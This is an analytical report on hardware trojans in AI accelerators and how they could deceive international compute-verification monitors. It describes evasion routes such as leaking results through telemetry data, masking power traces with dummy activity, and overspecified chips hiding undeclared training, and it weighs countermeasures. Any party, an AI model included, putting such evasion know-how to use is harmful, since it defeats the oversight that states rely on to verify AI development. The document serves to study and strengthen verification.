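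Hidden work also needs inputs, and it is of little use to the trojan's designer unless someone receives the results. The gateway on a data centre's outside links is meant to stop results from leaving, but a trojan could try to hide them in data that the verifier cannot recompute, such as temperature and fan-speed readings. Cankaya and colleagues would have the rules limit how much of this data may leave, and the verifier could check the amount later from the hashed records. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, an 810-gigabyte model would take about two and a half years to leave, but a one-page answer would take less than a second.

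How much these limits help depends on who planted the trojan and who knows about it.

### An operator and a manufacturer in the same state

If one of a state's companies makes the accelerators and another runs them, the manufacturer can build in a trojan and the operator can trigger it. The operator can also choose declared work that suits the trojan and leave it inactive while inspectors are testing. Cankaya warns that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and try out attacks in secret until one worked reliably.

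If the accelerator is trojaned, the verifier has no reliable figures for its speed, memory or energy per operation, so it can't put an upper limit on what the chip can do. The monitor can still limit what data leaves the building, and it can help confirm the declared results if the verifier recomputes them on other chips. These checks would hinder an operator that needs to move a large model or exchange gradients between monitored pods, but they would do little to stop one that wants short answers from a model it already has.

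A trojan has to be in the chip when it leaves the factory, so accelerators made before anybody designed the monitor can't contain one tailored to it. This gives the verifier some protection and favours monitors that fit existing accelerators. Those accelerators might still contain a general-purpose backdoor that the operator could adapt, and the manufacturer could change their firmware. Both sides also need to see the monitor's design to inspect it, and a manufacturer that has seen it can build a tailored trojan into its next generation of chips.

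The state also has to involve people who might reveal the secret. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires software-enforced approvals, several layers of sign-off and physical tests for anomalies. Hidden AI work needs staff too. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. A state could restrict the secret to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect that automation may reduce how many people AI development needs. Even so, hidden training on trojaned chips would need accomplices in chip design or manufacturing as well as in the data centre, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

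### A rival's chips in an honest operator's data centre

A trojan can also work against the operator. Suppose an honest operator buys accelerators from a company in a rival state that is also the verifier. A trojan in the chips later makes them waste power. The meter records the extra power accurately, but the declared work doesn't explain it, so the verifier accuses the operator of running hidden work.

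An extra 100 watts for an hour is 360 kilojoules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues assume for hidden work on an A100, that is enough for about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 63 per cent of what the chip can do in an hour at its 16-bit peak. However, the verifier can justify an accusation only if the reading exceeds its allowance for uncertainty. A wide allowance can conceal cheating, but it also protects an honest operator from being falsely accused.

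The operator could point out that the gateway recorded no unexplained traffic. It could re-run the same job with both sides watching, though the trojan might stay inactive that time. It could also have a neutral laboratory open one of the chips. If the laboratory found the trojan, the accusation would lose credibility and the manufacturer would probably lose customers worldwide. To frame an operator for large-scale hidden work, the rival would have to put the trojan in a great many of the operator's chips, leaving evidence in each one.

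In this case, the investigations Cankaya proposes for mismatches would have to establish who maliciously caused the reading, and a verifier whose own industry made the chips is a poor judge of that. He mentions the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute based on ambiguous technical evidence.

### A trojan that the operator does not know about

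An operator can unknowingly own trojaned chips even if nobody is trying to frame the operator. A foreign factory or an intelligence service might have altered the chips to steal model weights, corrupt results or shut the machines down in a crisis.

A monitor is more useful here than against a state that makes and runs its own chips, because the operator wants to find the trojan as much as the verifier does. Whoever planted it may have no accomplice in the building to connect a second cable or falsify the declaration. Stolen weights would then have to leave over links that the monitor records. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to recompute almost all outgoing traffic from the inputs, so data that a trojan added should cause a mismatch. Gaining some protection against spies might make the operator more willing to accept the monitor.

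The verifier could also detect spoiled results by rerunning some of the work on a different kind of chip. It might need many mismatches to tell the trojan apart from ordinary hardware faults. A monitor does not protect against a trojan that shuts the accelerator down.

When the verifier finds something, both honest and dishonest operators will deny responsibility. Asking to inspect the chips may help tell them apart, because an operator that knows nothing about the trojan has a reason to agree, while one that uses it has a reason to refuse. But either might refuse in order to protect trade secrets, so a refusal would not prove that the operator is dishonest.

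### What researchers know about trojans in accelerators

In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (2025), Islam, Tabassum and colleagues survey methods of security testing for these chips and mention that a trojan can leak data, stop a chip from working or corrupt its operations. These effects normally harm the chip's owner. Methods developed against such trojans may not work on one that helps the owner deceive a monitor.

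Baker and colleagues noticed a similar gap when they interviewed computer security experts. Several said their field does not usually assume that a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user are all working together against an outside verifier. As of early 2025, most of the technical problems Baker and colleagues list had received little or no research.

Engineers can look for trojans before manufacture by examining the code that describes the chip's circuits. Islam and colleagues cite a neural network that Yasaei and colleagues developed for this purpose, but say that such methods scale poorly and generally can't deal with several attacks in combination. A verifier that distrusts the designer also can't be sure it has received the real code.

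Tests on finished chips run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside. Penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the chip, depends heavily on the testers' skill. Each defence also tends to address only known attacks. Most of this research concerns GPUs, so a verifier would have less research to draw on if a rival used another kind of accelerator.

Islam's group has studied how memory errors and other hardware faults can make an AI model misclassify chosen inputs while it otherwise works normally. The group calls this research preliminary, and it examines the weaknesses of the models more than those of any particular accelerator. Still, it suggests that a small hardware disturbance could have a targeted effect that ordinary use would not reveal.

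Inspecting the silicon can reveal even an inactive trojan. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, scans each with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the declared layout. It then has to work out the circuit and check that the design itself contains no backdoor. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by doing much of the work in parallel, or by scanning only certain parts, such as the security circuits. Scanning only the security circuits might be enough for a verifier that wants to rely on the chip's attestations, but it would not rule out hidden computing power, which could be anywhere on the die.

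Inspecting a chip destroys it. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling records, so if 1 per cent of an operator's accelerators contained a trojan, inspectors would have to open about 300. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $9 million. If every chip contained the trojan, opening one could be enough.

Even a microscope may miss some trojans. Cankaya cites researchers who made one by changing only the doping, the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. It added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, which makes it nearly impossible to find. However, Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that careful scanning of selected areas could find analogue trojans, which exploit gradual changes in voltage instead of ordinary digital logic. Both claims can be true, since an analogue trojan may add parts visible in the layout.

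A trojan this small might disable a safeguard, but it can't add thousands of arithmetic units to a chip. However, chipmakers often switch off part of a die so they can sell chips with minor defects. The chip may therefore already contain spare units that a very small trojan could switch on.

### Comparing a suspect chip with a clean one

A laboratory can also look for a trojan without destroying the chip. It runs the same test programs on the suspect chip and on one known to be clean, often called a golden chip, and compares their power use, timing or emissions. If the difference is larger than the normal variation between chips, the suspect chip may contain extra circuits.

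On a large accelerator, this normal variation can hide a small trojan. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3 per cent between A100s. Suppose a chip with 50 billion transistors draws 60 watts when idle, and 10,000 of those transistors belong to an inactive trojan. If they draw as much as the average transistor, the trojan accounts for about 12 microwatts. A 2 per cent difference between two clean chips is 1.2 watts, or 100,000 times as much. A sensor close to one small area of the die would pick up less of this background, but the packaging and cooling equipment get in the way.

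The verifier can compare the accelerator with a clean chip most precisely when both run the same test, which is when a trojan has the least effect. A trojan that runs a large hidden job may draw tens or hundreds of watts, which is easy to measure, but by then the operator is choosing the work and the verifier no longer has a clean chip running the same test.

Finding a clean chip to use as a reference is another problem. Comparing chips with each other may expose a trojan that is in only a few of them, but not one that the designer put in all of them. The verifier could measure a random sample of chips, then take them apart and inspect them under a microscope. If they look clean, their measurements can serve as a reference for the other chips. But if the inspection misses a doping trojan, the trojan's effects become part of the reference.

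Baker and colleagues suggest using a high-level model of the chip's design to calculate how the chip should behave, which might expose unnecessary changes in its power use or emissions. This can work only if the model's errors are smaller than the trojan's effect. Gargiulo and Kulp mention a 2015 programme at DARPA, a US military research agency, on using physical emissions for security, including to detect unexpected programs on small devices. Detection is easier when the defender trusts the device and can first record its normal behaviour.

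### Whether several channels together do better

Each measurement leaves a set of possible explanations, and another measurement can rule some of them out but cannot add any. So a verifier that interprets the measurements correctly never learns less from several channels than from one. How much more it learns depends on whether the same trojan can make all the channels misleading.

Suppose three channels each miss a certain kind of trojan half the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the features that hide a trojan from one channel always hide it from the other two, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

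Deceiving the monitor through one channel can make it harder to deceive through another. If each accelerator in a training run draws 700 watts for 70 per cent of every cycle and 490 watts while it communicates for the rest, it averages 637 watts. A trojan could make the current look steady by adding useless activity during communication, but this would raise the average to 700 watts, and the operator would have to explain about 10 per cent more energy. If the operator declares more work to account for it, the verifier can recompute samples of that work, so most of it has to be genuine and takes up time that the hidden training could have used.

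An accelerator that is better than its specifications could avoid these difficulties. Suppose it secretly runs twice as fast as its maker claims and uses half the claimed energy per operation. It can finish the declared work in half the expected time and energy, then use the rest for an equal amount of hidden work. The total time and energy match the declaration, and every recomputed result is correct. A current probe would help only if the hidden work produced an unusual pattern. The operator would still have to find memory for the hidden work and get the results out.

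The chip's maker would have to achieve the necessary lead in energy efficiency and give up the profit from selling the chip at its true speed. Doubling the speed would also take more circuits or a faster clock. Inspection is most likely to find large structures, so it could catch this kind of trojan even though the power and recomputation checks would not.

Combining methods can cause errors if their assumptions conflict. One of Baker and colleagues' compute accounting methods assumes that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. Fingerprints can support this method, because an operator that found a much faster way to run the work might produce an unfamiliar pattern. But for training, the efficiency assumption conflicts with the cautious way Baker and colleagues estimate operations from energy. Efficient training usually recomputes some values, while the cautious estimate assumes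 that none are recomputed. A verifier that used both assumptions could wrongly accuse an honest operator.

Kimpson and colleagues measured only total energy, on A100s and H200s that they trusted, so their experiments do not show how well combined channels would work against a trojan. They left other channels to later research, but expect that adding electromagnetic and thermal measurements, or separate readings for each power line, would reduce the room for hidden work.

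A more detailed power recording might not help by itself. Kimpson and colleagues point out that if the energy per operation can change freely from moment to moment, the recording reveals no more about the amount of computation than the total energy does. Real chips limit how quickly power and clock speed can change, and a verifier that knew those limits could learn more. But if the chip is trojaned, the verifier might not know those limits either.

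Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining an external probe with other sensors, but they did not test this. Their disguises changed the training program but not the chip. The earlier comparison of a smart plug with an RTX 5080's telemetry used two channels, but the card was unaltered.

Researchers could test this on a small scale. One team would build a simple accelerator on FPGAs, put trojans into half the copies, and run declared and hidden work on them. A second team, without knowing which copies had trojans, would try to identify them from power, traffic and recomputed results, using each channel alone and then all three together, with the same false alarm rate each time so that the results could be compared. An FPGA is a poor substitute for a B200, but the experiment would suggest roughly how often the channels fail together. Baker and colleagues call for adversarial testing of verification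 methods more generally, perhaps by intelligence agencies or through an international competition.

### How often a trojan has to succeed

Cankaya is sceptical about chips, citing a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. He is fairly hopeful about monitoring, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to get past every layer of detection each time, since the verifier needs to catch it only once. If the penalty for getting caught were ten times what the state hoped to gain, a chance of detection above 10 per cent would be enough to deter it.

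If the verifier has an independent 5 per cent chance of catching the cheat each month, it has a 71 per cent chance of doing so within two years. Random sampling can provide this independence because the verifier checks different records each month. But a trojan that deceives the meter in January will probably deceive the same meter in December, for the same reason. If the trojan had a 5 per cent chance of failing against that meter, the verifier would not get a new 5 per cent chance of catching it every month.

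Other chances of detection do add up over time. Another employee may talk, inspectors may open another chip, or researchers may find a better method of analysis. Cankaya would let the verifier re-examine old traffic records with newer software, so a cheat would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. The verifier could do the same with recordings of the supply current. At 38,000 readings a second each, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 24 petabytes a year. The operator might insist on keeping the recordings under joint seal in its own building, since they could reveal some of its secrets.

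Inspectors could also store chips. Cankaya and colleagues note that nobody can patch a compromised chip design after deployment, and this is also a risk for the state that planted the trojan. If inspectors set aside 300 random accelerators from each large delivery, the state could later change its firmware and its declarations, but it could not remove the trojan from those chips, and a laboratory with better microscopes could still find it ten years later.
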